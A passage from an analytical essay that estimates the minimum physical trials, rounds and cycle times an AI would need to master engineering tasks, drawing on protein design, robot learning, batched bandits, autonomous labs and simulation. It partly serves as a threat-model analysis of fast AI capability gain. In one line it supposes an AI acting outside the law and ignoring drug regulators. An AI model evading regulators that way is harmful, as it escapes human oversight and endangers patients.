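Prior knowledge lowers the minimum number of trials. If textbooks and old logs leave only two plausible values for each setting, 1,024 recipes remain, and the minimum is ten pass-or-fail trials or two of the more detailed readings. The minimum also falls if many recipes work, as in the designs that Bostrom expects a smart designer to choose. If a million of the ten billion recipes were good enough, finding one could take as little as 13.3 bits of information, or 14 pass-or-fail trials.

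Yudkowsky and Soares suggest building something that works whichever of ten guesses is right. This may save only four trials, since four pass-or-fail trials could be enough to tell ten guesses apart. That saving matters if each trial means launching a satellite. But nobody can build a device that works for all 10¹⁰ recipes, so the AI still has to narrow them down to ten first.

### A setting that is not on the list

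These calculations assume that the working recipe is among the 10¹⁰ candidates. In the sapphire experiment, the grease on the thread mattered, and a physicist who never thought to vary it could have adjusted everything else for months without success.

An eleventh setting with ten values adds only 3.3 bits of uncertainty, so a learner that knows about it might need just four more pass-or-fail trials. Realising that the setting exists is harder. If it stays at the wrong value, every recipe fails. If it changes without anyone noticing, a recipe that worked on Monday fails on Tuesday, and the learner may put the difference down to chance.

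After enough unexplained failures, a good learner would suspect a missing variable and could search for it efficiently. Suppose there are a thousand candidates and one of them is responsible. By changing half of the remaining candidates in each trial and seeing whether the result changes, the learner could find the one responsible in ten trials, whereas testing them one by one would take about 500 on average. But this requires equipment on which someone can safely change 500 things at once, which isn't possible with a power station or a blast furnace.

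The learner also can't test a variable that is missing from its list of possible causes, or one that its instruments don't detect. For example, a camera can't detect phosphorus in iron. An AI that knows modern metallurgy would order a chemical analysis straight away, so prior knowledge can replace many trials, though in a new industry the relevant knowledge may not exist.

### Protein designs that bind

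Recent work on proteins shows how far prior knowledge can cut the number of trials. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described laboratory tests of small proteins that GPT-6.2 had helped design, each meant to bind to one of five human proteins. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*.

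If every design independently has the same chance p of success, the average number of tries per success is 1/p, or about nine. The chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which reaches about 95% at 26 tries. That is very few compared with the roughly 10⁷⁸ possible sequences for a chain of 60 amino acids, each of which can be any of 20 kinds.

The chance of success clearly varied by target, though. Of the 35 successes, 18 were for the easiest target, IL-17A, and only one was for the hardest, TrkA. If the laboratory divided the designs about equally, with 64 for each target, a 95% chance of success would take about ten tries for IL-17A and about 190 for TrkA. The TrkA figure is very uncertain because it depends on one success, but anyone who relied on the average for TrkA would badly underestimate the number of tries needed.

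OpenAI's results also show more directly how much prior knowledge helps. For one target, VEGF-A, eight of the new designs bound, or about 12% if the designs were split equally among the targets. When the model started from a known structure and only had to write a new amino-acid sequence for it, 62% bound. By the same calculation, the number of tries needed for a 95% chance of at least one binder falls from 23 to four.

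General intelligence doesn't seem to guarantee a better success rate than specialised training. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares the 10.9% with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model. A fair comparison would need both models to design for the same targets. GPT-6.2 also had help from specialised programs, which supplied the amino-acid sequences and removed weak designs before the laboratory made any. The 26 tries therefore exclude designs rejected by computer, and a general model and several specialised ones needed that many together.

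A useful protein has to do more than bind, and Faisal notes that OpenAI published no data on how strongly the proteins bind or whether they are toxic. If one binder in ten passed a second test, and one in ten of those passed a third, a success would take about 920 designs on average. A learner that improved its designs after each failure would need fewer.

An AI building a whole organism would need many parts to work together. Suppose it needed ten new proteins, and each design had a 10.9% chance of working. If it could test each protein separately, it would need about 92 tries on average. If it could only test all ten together and learn whether the whole set worked, it would need more than four billion. Yudkowsky and Soares's guess of a week for designing genomes therefore depends heavily on how much of an organism the AI could test in pieces, unless its designs succeeded far more often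 than today's.

### How much practice robots need

Robots used to need a very large number of trials to learn manual skills. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, cites QT-Opt, an early system that learned to grasp objects from more than 580,000 real grasps. Developers now usually start with a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model has already trained on many tasks, so it only has to adapt to the new one.

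Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, trained such a model on its own attempts at making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025) describes the method. The robot practises by itself, and people correct some of its mistakes. A second network estimates how well each attempt is going, so that training can favour actions that turned out better than expected. The company then retrains the model on the whole batch of attempts, and the robot practises again. This roughly halved the number of failures and, on some of the harder tasks, more than doubled the work the robot completed in a given time.

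Newer methods need less practice. *RL Token* (2026) leaves the large model mostly unchanged and trains two small networks to adjust its movements. This made robots faster and more reliable within a few hours. In *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026), robots needed an average of 19.1 minutes of practice data to succeed in 30 out of 30 attempts at every task, including hitting a pool ball into a pocket and putting a flower into a wine bottle.

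Some robots can attempt a new task after seeing it once. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li Yuan, 2026) describes GEN-1.5, a model from the company Generalist. A researcher demonstrates a task for 3 to 12 seconds with a pair of simple grippers, and the robot then tries it with the objects in new positions, without further training. After learning to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, the robot also managed it with a banana. Generalist compares the demonstration to reminding the model of something it could almost do already.

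The model could almost do it because of extensive earlier practice. Its predecessor, GEN-1, had trained on more than 500,000 hours of data. A 20-year-old who has been awake 16 hours a day has about 117,000 hours of experience in total, and could probably put a flower into a bottle on the first attempt. Robots therefore still learn less from each hour than people do, even though they can now pick up some new tasks in minutes.

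The delay depends on the extra practice, since the 500,000 hours are already done. Nineteen minutes is a reasonable guess for a task that resembles the ones in the training data. It would be far too low for polishing a lithography mirror, where the robot would have to notice errors smaller than any it had handled before.

Real workplaces also bring problems that the developers didn't foresee. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) describes how the company helped other firms with difficulties such as an inside-out garment and an ingredient that wouldn't stay in the scoop. The firms collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to demonstrate next. One of them, Almond, had a robot removing rough edges from metal parts after four days of this. That is much longer than 19 minutes, but it includes the time people spent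 finding out what the robot needed to practise. Physical Intelligence chose to advertise this success, so other tasks have probably taken longer.

### Trials to check that the skill is reliable

An AI may need many more trials to confirm that it has a skill than to learn it. A robot that fails one time in ten still has about a 4% chance of succeeding 30 times in a row, so 30 successes in 30 trials are good evidence of a success rate above 90% but weak evidence of anything much higher. The 40-job plant example assumed a success rate of 99.5% for each job. Showing with the same confidence that a robot fails less than one time in 200 would take about 600 successes in a row.

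Greater intelligence doesn't reduce the number of trials needed if the AI learns only whether each trial passed or failed. The AI could need fewer trials if it measured how close each success came to failure. For example, if a plug always goes in within a tenth of a millimetre of the centre and the socket allows a whole millimetre, a few dozen trials may be enough to show that the process is reliable.

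The AI can also skip the check where mistakes do little harm. A robot that sometimes drops a part can just pick it up again, so it can start work without the check and get the 600 trials from its ordinary work. A bad weld on a high-pressure pipe could burst, so the AI would have to do the test welds first or X-ray every weld it made.

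## How long the trials take when many run at once

Showing that a robot fails less than one time in 200 takes about 600 test runs without a failure, but 600 identical robots could do those runs in the time one robot takes to do one. The runs form a single *round*, a set of trials that can run at the same time because none depends on another's result. The learner needs the results of each round before it can choose the trials in the next. The *cycle time* is the time from starting a trial to having its result. More equipment can shorten a round by running more of its trials at once, but it can't shorten the cycle time or remove a round that depends on an earlier one's results.

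Suppose a learner needs six rounds of 100 trials, each trial takes a day, and choosing and setting up a round takes another day. With one machine, the work takes 6 × (100 + 1) = 606 days. With 100 machines, it takes 6 × (1 + 1) = 12 days, and with 10,000 machines it still takes 12. An AI that planned and set up each round almost instantly could cut this to about six days. Going lower would require shorter trials or fewer rounds.

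Some equipment is also hard to duplicate. Hundreds of protein reactions fit on a hand-sized plastic plate, but building a hundred blast furnaces to test a hundred recipes at once would be impractical.

### Using more trials to save rounds

A learner can find which of a thousand variables is responsible for a failure in ten rounds by halving the list each time, or in one round by running ten trials at once. To do it in one round, it numbers the variables in binary, which takes ten digits. The first trial changes every variable whose first digit is 1, the second changes every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. The result differs only in the trials that changed the responsible variable, so the ten results give the digits of its number. This works only if exactly one variable is responsible, it is on the list, and the results contain no errors.

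Running trials at the same time often reduces the number of rounds but requires more trials in total. For example, if a gauge shows whether a setting was too high, finding the right one of ten values takes up to four trials run one after another, or one round of nine trials run at once.

Real results are noisy as well. Mathematicians call the problem of choosing between options with noisy results a *multi-armed bandit*, after a row of slot machines that pay out at different unknown rates. In *Batched bandit problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016) considered a doctor with two treatments, T patients and no idea which treatment is better. They measured each strategy by its *regret*, which is how much worse the patients do in total than if all of them had received the better treatment. A doctor who sees each result before treating the next patient can keep the regret to about √T, however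 large or small the difference between the treatments. If the doctor must treat the patients in M rounds and sees results only at the end of each round, the lowest achievable regret is about T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))).

For 10,000 patients, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this gives:

| Rounds | Worst-case regret, compared with treating one patient at a time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times as much |
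| 2 | 4.6 times |
| 3 | 1.9 times |
| 4 | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 1.2 times |

With one round, the doctor learns nothing until everyone has had a treatment. A second round removes most of the harm this causes, and rounds after the fifth add little.

Under this strategy, half the patients get each treatment in every round but the last. If one treatment is clearly ahead at the end of a round, all later patients get it. If neither is ever clearly ahead, the patients in the last round get the one with the better average. The first round is small, which limits the harm if one treatment is much worse.

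In simulations with 10,000 to 40,000 normally distributed results, a strategy with five rounds did better than a standard method that used about 50. In other simulations, the standard method usually had lower regret but took far more rounds. For a medical study that measures each outcome after six months, Perchet and colleagues calculated that their strategy would take a year and a half, while the standard method could need 56 rounds, or 28 years.

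Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended this to any number of options, with a strategy that drops the clearly worse ones after each round. They proved that the number of rounds needed to get close to the best worst-case regret grows only with log log T, where T is the number of trials, so going from ten thousand trials to a hundred million adds about one round. Letting the learner choose each round's size as it goes hardly helps. Having a hundred times as many options raises the regret about tenfold.

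These results favor a learner with a lot of equipment, but they apply only when it can list its options beforehand. If the right recipe isn't on the list, five efficient rounds will find only the best recipe that is. Regret also matters more in trials on patients than it would for an AI testing welds. The AI could scrap the bad welds, and its final choice would matter most, so it might use even fewer rounds.

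### When each answer changes the next question

Training a neural network is less forgiving. At each step, the training program measures the network's errors on a batch of examples, estimates which small changes would reduce them, and makes those changes. The best direction is then slightly different, so it has to measure again. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, found that the number of successive steps, S, and the total number of examples, E, roughly follow

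(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1,

where S_min and E_min are the fewest steps and the fewest examples that could reach the same performance.

With a small batch, the estimated direction of each step is mostly noise, and doubling the batch helps almost as much as taking twice as many steps. Once the batch is big enough to give nearly the right direction, doubling it again adds almost nothing, and no amount of data gets the number of steps below a fixed minimum. A developer who accepts twice the minimum number of steps needs twice the minimum number of examples. Getting within 10% of the minimum number of steps takes 11 times the minimum number of examples.

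McCandlish and colleagues tested their theory on eight tasks, and it predicted the largest useful batch size to within about a factor of ten. That size ranged from tens of thousands of examples for recognising images to millions for playing the video game Dota 2. It also grew during training as the network improved.

Applying this formula to physical trials is only an analogy. The formula describes one way of training networks, by small steps in whatever direction currently looks best, whereas a good scientist can jump to a very different recipe after one surprising result. But if learning to polish a mirror followed the same curve, with minimums of 20 rounds and 2,000 trials, the learner could use 40 rounds of 100 trials or 22 rounds of 1,000. At a week per round, ten times as much equipment would cut the time from 40 weeks to 22, and unlimited equipment would cut it only to 20.

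The bandit results look more hopeful because a doctor comparing two treatments has the same two options in every round. The number of rounds a project needs therefore depends a good deal on whether the AI can specify the later experiments before seeing the earlier results.

### Seventeen days in the A-Lab

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, makes inorganic powders. Robots mix the ingredients, heat them in one of four furnaces, grind the product and identify it by X-ray. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the lab chose its recipes. Programs trained on published recipes proposed up to five for each target material. If none worked, another program used the results, together with calculated reaction energies, to choose what to try next.

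The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day. According to the corrected paper, it made 36 of its 57 targets. For 30 of the 36, one of the initial recipes worked, so the A-Lab could have listed the successful recipe before it started. The other six required recipes based on the results of earlier failures.

The A-Lab heated each sample for only four hours. This kept the cycle short, but 11 of the 17 clear failures involved reactions that were too slow. When the researchers reground the failed products by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, they made two more of the targets. A learner that shortens its trials to fit in more of them can reject recipes that only needed more time.

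The original A-Lab paper reported 41 new materials. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none was new. The A-Lab's targets were crystals in which each element has its own positions, but they thought that two-thirds of the reported successes were probably known materials with the same elements scattered over shared positions. They also found that the software for reading the X-ray patterns was unreliable, and that mixtures of known compounds could explain some patterns better.

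In *Author Correction*, published in Nature in 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that "new" had meant new to the platform, "not necessarily new to science." They had rechecked the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 successes, while the other four were inconclusive. The corrected paper counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes, which removes some of the disagreement, but the two groups still interpret some of the patterns differently.

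Whether a material was new to science wouldn't matter to an AI that needed it. Misidentifying the product would be more serious, because the next round would start from a false result, so the cycle time has to include a reliable check. The A-Lab's automatic analysis was quick, but people took more than two years to publish a settled list of what it had made in 17 days. Most of that delay probably came from the slow pace of academic dispute, and a careful re-analysis alone might have taken weeks.

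### Six rounds of protein recipes

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran a larger experiment with GPT-5, a model from August 2025. They wanted to lower the cost of *cell-free protein synthesis*, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and the contents of broken-up bacteria. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the method in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed plates of 78 recipes, with four copies of each recipe. Ginkgo's robots filled the plates, kept them warm and measured how brightly the fluorescent test protein glowed. GPT-5 then received the results and designed the next round.

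In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested about 36,000 recipes on 580 plates. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published result of $698.

The reactions usually took 20 hours, so six successive reactions would take five days, or about 3% of the six months. The rest of the time included running hundreds of plates through the machines and a lot of work by people. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the programs that controlled the robots, and they prepared and loaded the chemicals. In the first round, copies of the same recipe gave results that varied by more than 40% on some plates, a problem recorded in GPT-5's notes. The staff diluted some solutions so the robots could dispense them more accurately, and made another more alkaline to keep its contents dissolved. The typical variation fell to 17%. The staff also bought chemicals that GPT-5 had suggested,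 redesigned the DNA and found a better way to prepare the bacterial extract.

The last three rounds took two months in total, half as long as the first three. This suggests that solving such problems sped up the later rounds, and an AI with better robots could probably go much faster. But the problems involved the kind of details that a recipe leaves out, and people supplied the practical fixes. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), acknowledges that laboratory work "still involves practical details that need experienced operators."

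It's also unclear how much GPT-5 learned from one round to the next. Performance jumped in the fourth round, but that was also when GPT-5 first had internet access and a copy of the paper with the previous record, and when the better DNA and extract arrived.

Small trials can mislead too. The recipe that was cheapest in 2-millilitre tubes made about 3 grams of protein per litre there, but only 0.29 on the plates, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture. That was the lowest plate yield among the six best recipes. The researchers found the recipe because they retested a varied selection of promising ones by hand in tubes. An AI that shrinks its trials to run thousands at once may also need a slower round at full size before it can rely on the results.

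### Planning in minutes, checking in weeks

Planning now takes very little of the cycle. In *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 for a solar-cell material that nobody had tried and that a laboratory could make. The agent searched their database, rejected its first choice because the reaction would release too little energy, and chose another compound, all in 4 minutes and 20 seconds. They write that checking a synthesis needs a laboratory and often weeks of work. If the check took two weeks, an AI that planned instantly would shorten the cycle by about 0.02%. Planning better could save far more time if it made a whole round of laboratory work unnecessary.

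Laboratory automation is spreading, but so far it seems to have had a limited effect on materials science as a whole. Robots now work around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*), and materials researchers at the University of Nottingham gained their own automated laboratory in November (Attwood, 2026, *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery*). *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) finds that automated synthesis has not considerably changed the overall rate of discovery, while computers predict new materials orders of magnitude faster than laboratories can make them.

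Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Desk* that most academic laboratories do even routine work such as pipetting by hand, because robots are still expensive and inflexible. They interviewed 12 scientists about their physical work. In one of their examples, a nuclear physicist makes delicate fuel capsules in a clean room, where a moment's inattention can ruin months of work.

Accidents like this lengthen the average cycle. If a trial takes six months and has a one in three chance of being spoiled at the end, a researcher who runs one at a time will wait nine months on average for a result. Extra equipment does help here. If the researcher runs three copies at once, the chance of losing all three to independent accidents is 1 in 27, so there will nearly always be a result after six months.

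### Waiting for crops, corrosion and patients

Some trials are slow because the process being tested is slow. A plant breeder can sow a thousand varieties in a thousand plots, but still has to wait until the end of the season for them to ripen. Using fields in both hemispheres can give two seasons a year, and growing plants indoors under long hours of light can give more than two for some crops. But indoor plants aren't exposed to the droughts and pests of a real field, so the breeder still needs some outdoor seasons before relying on a new variety.

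Better measurement can shorten the wait if the process causes detectable changes early on. Suppose a pipe has a wall 10 millimetres thick and loses 0.1 millimetres a year to corrosion. The wall would take 50 years to lose half its thickness, but a gauge that can detect a change of one micrometre would show the loss after about four days. An AI could then compare a hundred alloys within weeks. The comparison would be wrong if the rate changed later, for example because a protective layer broke down or the corrosion became concentrated in small pits.

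Medicine has the same problem with early signs. Cancer drug trials often measure how many patients are alive after one or three years, as Perchet and colleagues point out. A scan after two months is quicker, but a drug that shrinks tumours doesn't always make patients live longer.

AI has not removed this wait for the drugs it helps to find. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced that it had treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. Phase 3 is the large trial that usually comes before approval, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Recruiting at more hospitals or a quicker review by regulators might shorten this, but adding patients doesn't make each patient's lungs change faster. An AI acting outside the law could ignore the regulators, but it would still have to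 wait for a drug's effect to show, even if that took a year.

### Ageing a part in an oven

Engineers often speed up slow failures by making conditions harsher. Many of the chemical changes that age electronic parts run faster when hot, at a rate proportional to e^(−E/kT). This is the Arrhenius rule. T is the temperature in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin), and E is the *activation energy*, which measures how strongly the process responds to heat. A part therefore ages faster in the test than in use by a factor of

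e^((E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)).

A part that will run at 55°C (328 K) can be tested at 125°C (398 K). If the activation energy is 0.7 electronvolts (eV), the part ages about 78 times faster at the higher temperature, so a test of ten years' use takes about 47 days. An AI with enough ovens could test a thousand designs in the same 47 days.

The result depends heavily on the activation energy. If the true value is 0.5 eV, the factor is only 22, and surviving the 47 days shows only that a part can last about three years. The AI could check the value by ageing other samples at lower temperatures and comparing how fast they deteriorate. All the samples could start on the same day, but the cooler ones would take longer. Even if 0.7 eV is right, they would need 138 days at 105°C, or 459 days at 85°C, to reach the equivalent of ten years.

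A part may also fail in more than one way. A second process with an activation energy of 0.3 eV would speed up only about 6.5 times, so the 47-day test would cover just ten months of it. The part could pass the test and then fail in its second year. Heat can also cause failures that would never happen in use, for example by softening a plastic that stays hard at 55°C, and the AI might then reject a good design. The rule doesn't cover damage caused mainly by something other than steady heat, such as vibration, moisture or repeated warming and cooling. Engineers have separate tests for these, but damage from a combination of causes may show up only in service.

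Where an early failure would do little harm, the AI could install the parts on the day the test began instead of waiting for it to finish. The samples in the oven would age faster than the installed parts. If the samples failed at an equivalent age of six years, the AI would find out after 28 days and have almost six years to replace the parts in use.

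## Replacing physical trials with simulation

An AI could avoid waiting for physical trials by simulating them. A simulated robot never breaks, and thousands of copies can practise at once. The time saved depends on the *simulation gap*, the drop in performance when a skill learned in simulation moves to real equipment.

### How a robot practises in simulation

Developers build a model of the robot and the objects it will handle, including their shapes, masses, joints and motors. A physics program calculates how everything moves, a few thousandths of a second at a time. The developers also vary the model at random, so that in one practice run the floor is slippery and the motors respond late, and in the next the object is unusually heavy.

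A neural network controls the simulated robot. At first, the robot's movements are more or less random. The network gets a reward when a movement brings the robot closer to the goal, and training makes the rewarded movements more likely. The developers then run the trained network on the real robot.

The random variation is needed because no simulator is exact. A network that has practised with only one value of friction may come to depend on it, but one that has learned to handle a wide range will often cope with the real value, even if nobody has measured it. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), lists the method's final steps as testing the network on the real robot, correcting the simulation and training again. Each correction therefore needs another round of physical trials.

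### The hand that turned a Rubik's cube

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to train a five-fingered robot hand. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, and the hand had to turn them without dropping the cube.

The researchers sent the same commands to the real hand and the simulated one, and adjusted the simulation until its joints moved like the real ones. They matched the cube only roughly. Training began with a single value for each setting, and the software widened the range of values whenever the network performed well. By the end, the simulated cube's weight varied from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the true value is 9.8). The network earned five points for each completed move and lost 20 for dropping the cube.

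The system practised for about 13,000 simulated years over several months. The researchers then tested the real hand ten times on a sequence of 43 moves. It completed the whole sequence twice and at least half of it six times. If every move had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 96% to 98%, so a small error rate per move was enough to make the hand unreliable over a whole cube.

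The hand also never finished the 43-move sequence using cameras alone to track the cube. In the successful runs, cameras tracked the cube's position, but sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. The camera-only runs fell short even though the researchers had cut a corner off each centre sticker to make the angles easier to see.

According to OpenAI, its project to solve a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand began in May 2017, and a simulated hand solved the cube that July. A year later the real hand could manipulate only a plain block, and it didn't solve the cube until October 2019. Success in simulation took about two months, and getting the skill to work on a real hand took another 27.

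### Walking, grasping and assembly since then

Walking learned in simulation now transfers well to real robots. In *SSR*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 4,096 simulated humanoids at once on a single graphics card. The real robot climbed or descended stairs in all 40 attempts, and crossed a 90-centimetre gap, wider than any in its training, in 17 of 20. Outdoors, it walked 1.3 kilometres over stairs, slopes and rough ground without a misstep. In *RPL* (2026), however, a humanoid completed only six of ten runs over about 200 metres of slopes, stairs and stepping stones, where a misstep ended the run.

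Results for grasping depend more on the task. In *DexGrasp-Zero* (2026), three robot hands picked up single everyday objects in 88%, 86% and 72% of attempts. In *MoDex* (2026), a hand that had to grasp two objects together succeeded about half the time. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best of five networks trained only on simulated data averaged a 25% success rate on tasks such as pouring and hanging a mug on a rack.

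Assembly is harder because parts have to fit. The robot hand in *Play2Perfect* (2026) succeeded in 42 of 60 attempts at jobs such as tight insertion and screwing in a leg, and most of its failures came in the final stage, when the parts were touching. *SPARR* (Guo, Akinola and colleagues, 2026) used ten insertion tasks that a simulated robot completed more than 99% of the time. On the real robot, the success rate was at best about 80%, and on one task it was 65%. After the robot practised with real parts for half an hour, while a second network learned to correct the one trained in simulation, success rose to between 95% and 100%, which meets the minimum of 95% that factories typically need.

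Guo and colleagues also trained a robot without simulation, and after half an hour of real practice it did about as well as the one trained with simulation. But people had shown it what to do and kept correcting its mistakes. In this case, simulation mainly replaced the human teachers, and the robot still needed the half hour with real parts. Replacing the teachers would be valuable to an AI that had no one willing to teach it.

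### Where the simulation gap comes from

**Contact and friction.** Real surfaces deform under pressure and alternate between sticking and slipping. To run quickly, most simulators replace this behavior with a few points of contact and a simple friction formula. Small errors in the contact values often produce unrealistic motion, according to *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026). In *HANDFUL* (2026), nine ways of grasping an object all scored well in simulation, but their scores varied widely on the real robot. The researchers suspect that grasps with more stable contact lost less performance in the move to the real robot.

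**Soft materials.** Most robot simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports that a humanoid trained with ordinary random variation fell on a gym mat six centimetres thick. The researchers repeated the training several times, and the robot fell every time. It stayed up when they also added random disturbances to its joint forces during training. Thin fabric is also a problem. *SimWeaver* (2026) explains that grippers with no sense of touch close with nearly full force to stop the cloth slipping, which leaves little room for several layers.

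Simulators usually leave out changes in the machine itself, such as joints loosening, motors heating up and batteries losing voltage under load. Akkaya and colleagues retested an older network on a simpler task, turning a block, and it averaged four successful turns before failing, down from 18.8. They thought this was probably because they had modified both the hand and the simulation since the earlier test. Wear also changes a machine, even when nobody modifies it.

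**Quantities nobody measured.** Some quantities are hard to measure, and manufacturers hide others. Aljalbout and colleagues note that motor controllers often contain filters and safety limits that users can't see. These details are relational tacit knowledge, so an AI could ask the maker about them or measure how the motor responds. Camera errors can matter just as much. In *DiffuDepGrasp* (2025), a robot trained with realistic depth-camera errors grasped familiar kinds of object in 97.5% of attempts. Two comparison networks trained without realistic errors did reasonably well in simulation but never succeeded on the real robot.

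Training can make all of these problems worse, because it rewards whatever works in the simulation. A network may learn a movement that succeeds only because the simulated physics is wrong. A superhuman learner would presumably find more such movements, so it would have to be better at recognising them.

### Learned world models

A *world model* is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what a robot's cameras or other sensors will show after each action. To test the network that controls the robot, a program gives it a predicted image, lets it choose an action, predicts the next image and repeats. The world model can learn how cloth moves from the recordings, so nobody has to write down the cloth's friction.

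In some tests, success rates predicted by a world model have closely tracked real ones. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared the two for six robot-control networks over 540 evaluations and found a correlation of 0.983. However, the world model received each sequence of actions in advance, so its mistakes couldn't lead the controlling network to choose a different action. *ProWorld* (2026) let controlling networks choose actions in response to the world model's output and still found a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two rival world models.

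Simulated success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be consistently biased. A robot that always failed in reality would appear to succeed about 11% of the time in simulation, according to the line *ProWorld* fitted to its results. The figure was 18% before the researchers added recordings of failures to the training data. *DreamTrue* (2026) found a similar bias in an existing world model, which showed robots completing tasks after grasps that had failed.

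Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, tested how well seven world models reproduced failures. In the main tests, they compared the models with a conventional simulator, so the errors could be larger in reality. In 400 of 420 comparisons, the world models understated how much the success rate changed when an object was moved, turned or resized. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut the success rate from 100% to zero, but four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

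The model that best predicted which robots would succeed was also poor at predicting the stage at which they would fail. The correlation was 0.05, compared with 0.90 between two runs of the reference simulator. An AI could use a good world model to discard its weakest ideas before trying the rest, but I wouldn't trust current models to show that a robot fails less than once in 200 attempts.

### Digital twins

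A *digital twin* is a simulation of a particular machine or plant, kept up to date with measurements from it. *GraspTwin* (2026) describes a very small one, covering the objects in front of a robot arm. The system improves a grasp in the twin before the arm attempts it. The researchers made 40 real attempts at ten tasks. Overall success differed from the simulated result by 9.2%, compared with a 27.7% drop for a method that couldn't refine its grasps this way. The twin prevented failed grasps, but the researchers still needed the 40 attempts to find out how far they could trust it.

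A twin of a power station would have to cover much more. An AI could use it to practise starting the turbine thousands of times without damaging anything. But most of the measurements would come from normal operation, so the twin could match years of logs and still be wrong about what happens when a pump seizes. Operators could check some faults on site, for example by switching off a pump that has a spare, but they wouldn't test faults that would wreck the turbine.

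### How much time simulation can save

Suppose a project needs 500 days of physical trials. If simulation removes 90% of that time, 50 days remain, so the work goes at most ten times faster. If it removes 99%, five days remain, and the limit is a hundred times. In general, if simulation replaces a share p of the trial time and runs s times faster than reality, the work goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster.

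In the insertion tasks, Guo and colleagues ran 25 million simulated steps within a day. One real robot, taking 15 actions a second, would need about 19 days to complete as many steps. So s was roughly 20, though more computers could raise it.

| Share of trial time replaced | Speed-up if simulation takes no time | Speed-up if simulation runs 20 times faster than reality |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.9 times |
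| 90% | 10 times | 6.9 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 17 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 20 times |

These percentages refer to time, and the share of trials replaced can be very different. The learner that needed six rounds of 100 trials finished in 12 days with 100 machines. Simulating 90 of the trials in every round would remove 90% of the physical trials but save no time, because the other ten would still take a day. Simulating five whole rounds would save ten days, but the simulation would have to be accurate enough for the learner to choose the last round's trials correctly.

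The limit also applies to the whole project. If building equipment took 500 days in addition to the 500 days of trials, removing 90% of the trial time would cut the total from 1,000 days to 550, making the project less than twice as fast.

### Whether the simulator needs the measurements it replaces

One objection is that this approach is circular, because an accurate simulator needs accurate values for friction, mass and so on, and people get those from physical tests. *D-REX* (2026), which trains robots to grasp tools, acknowledges that its method depends on first identifying the object's mass. Worse, developers can't vary a factor in the simulator if they don't know about it. If Bessemer's licensees had been able to simulate his process, they would have left out the phosphorus, and the simulation would have predicted good steel every time.

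But one set of measurements can serve many tasks. In *D-REX*, researchers trained a robot with one electric screwdriver and then gave it data on the shape and mass of a smaller one. With no further training, the robot did only slightly worse in ten trials. The measurements can also be quick. *ZeroBot* (2026) builds a simulation of an unfamiliar object and trains a robot to handle it from scratch in under seven minutes.

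*Zero-HLM* (2026) tested whether varied simulated demonstrations, which are easy to produce, can make up for a lack of real ones. With 100 demonstrations per task, humanoids trained on simulated data succeeded 43% of the time and those trained on real data 47%. With 800 simulated demonstrations, success rose to 67%. When the researchers changed the starting positions, locations or objects, humanoids trained on the 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 23% for those trained on the 100 real ones. Training on 800 real demonstrations might have done as well, but collecting them would have taken much more work.

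A network can also do some of the measuring itself. The one that controlled the Rubik's cube hand had a memory, so it could learn how a particular cube behaved while handling it. In simulated tests, this learning cut the time to flip the cube from about 5.6 seconds at first to about four after some practice.

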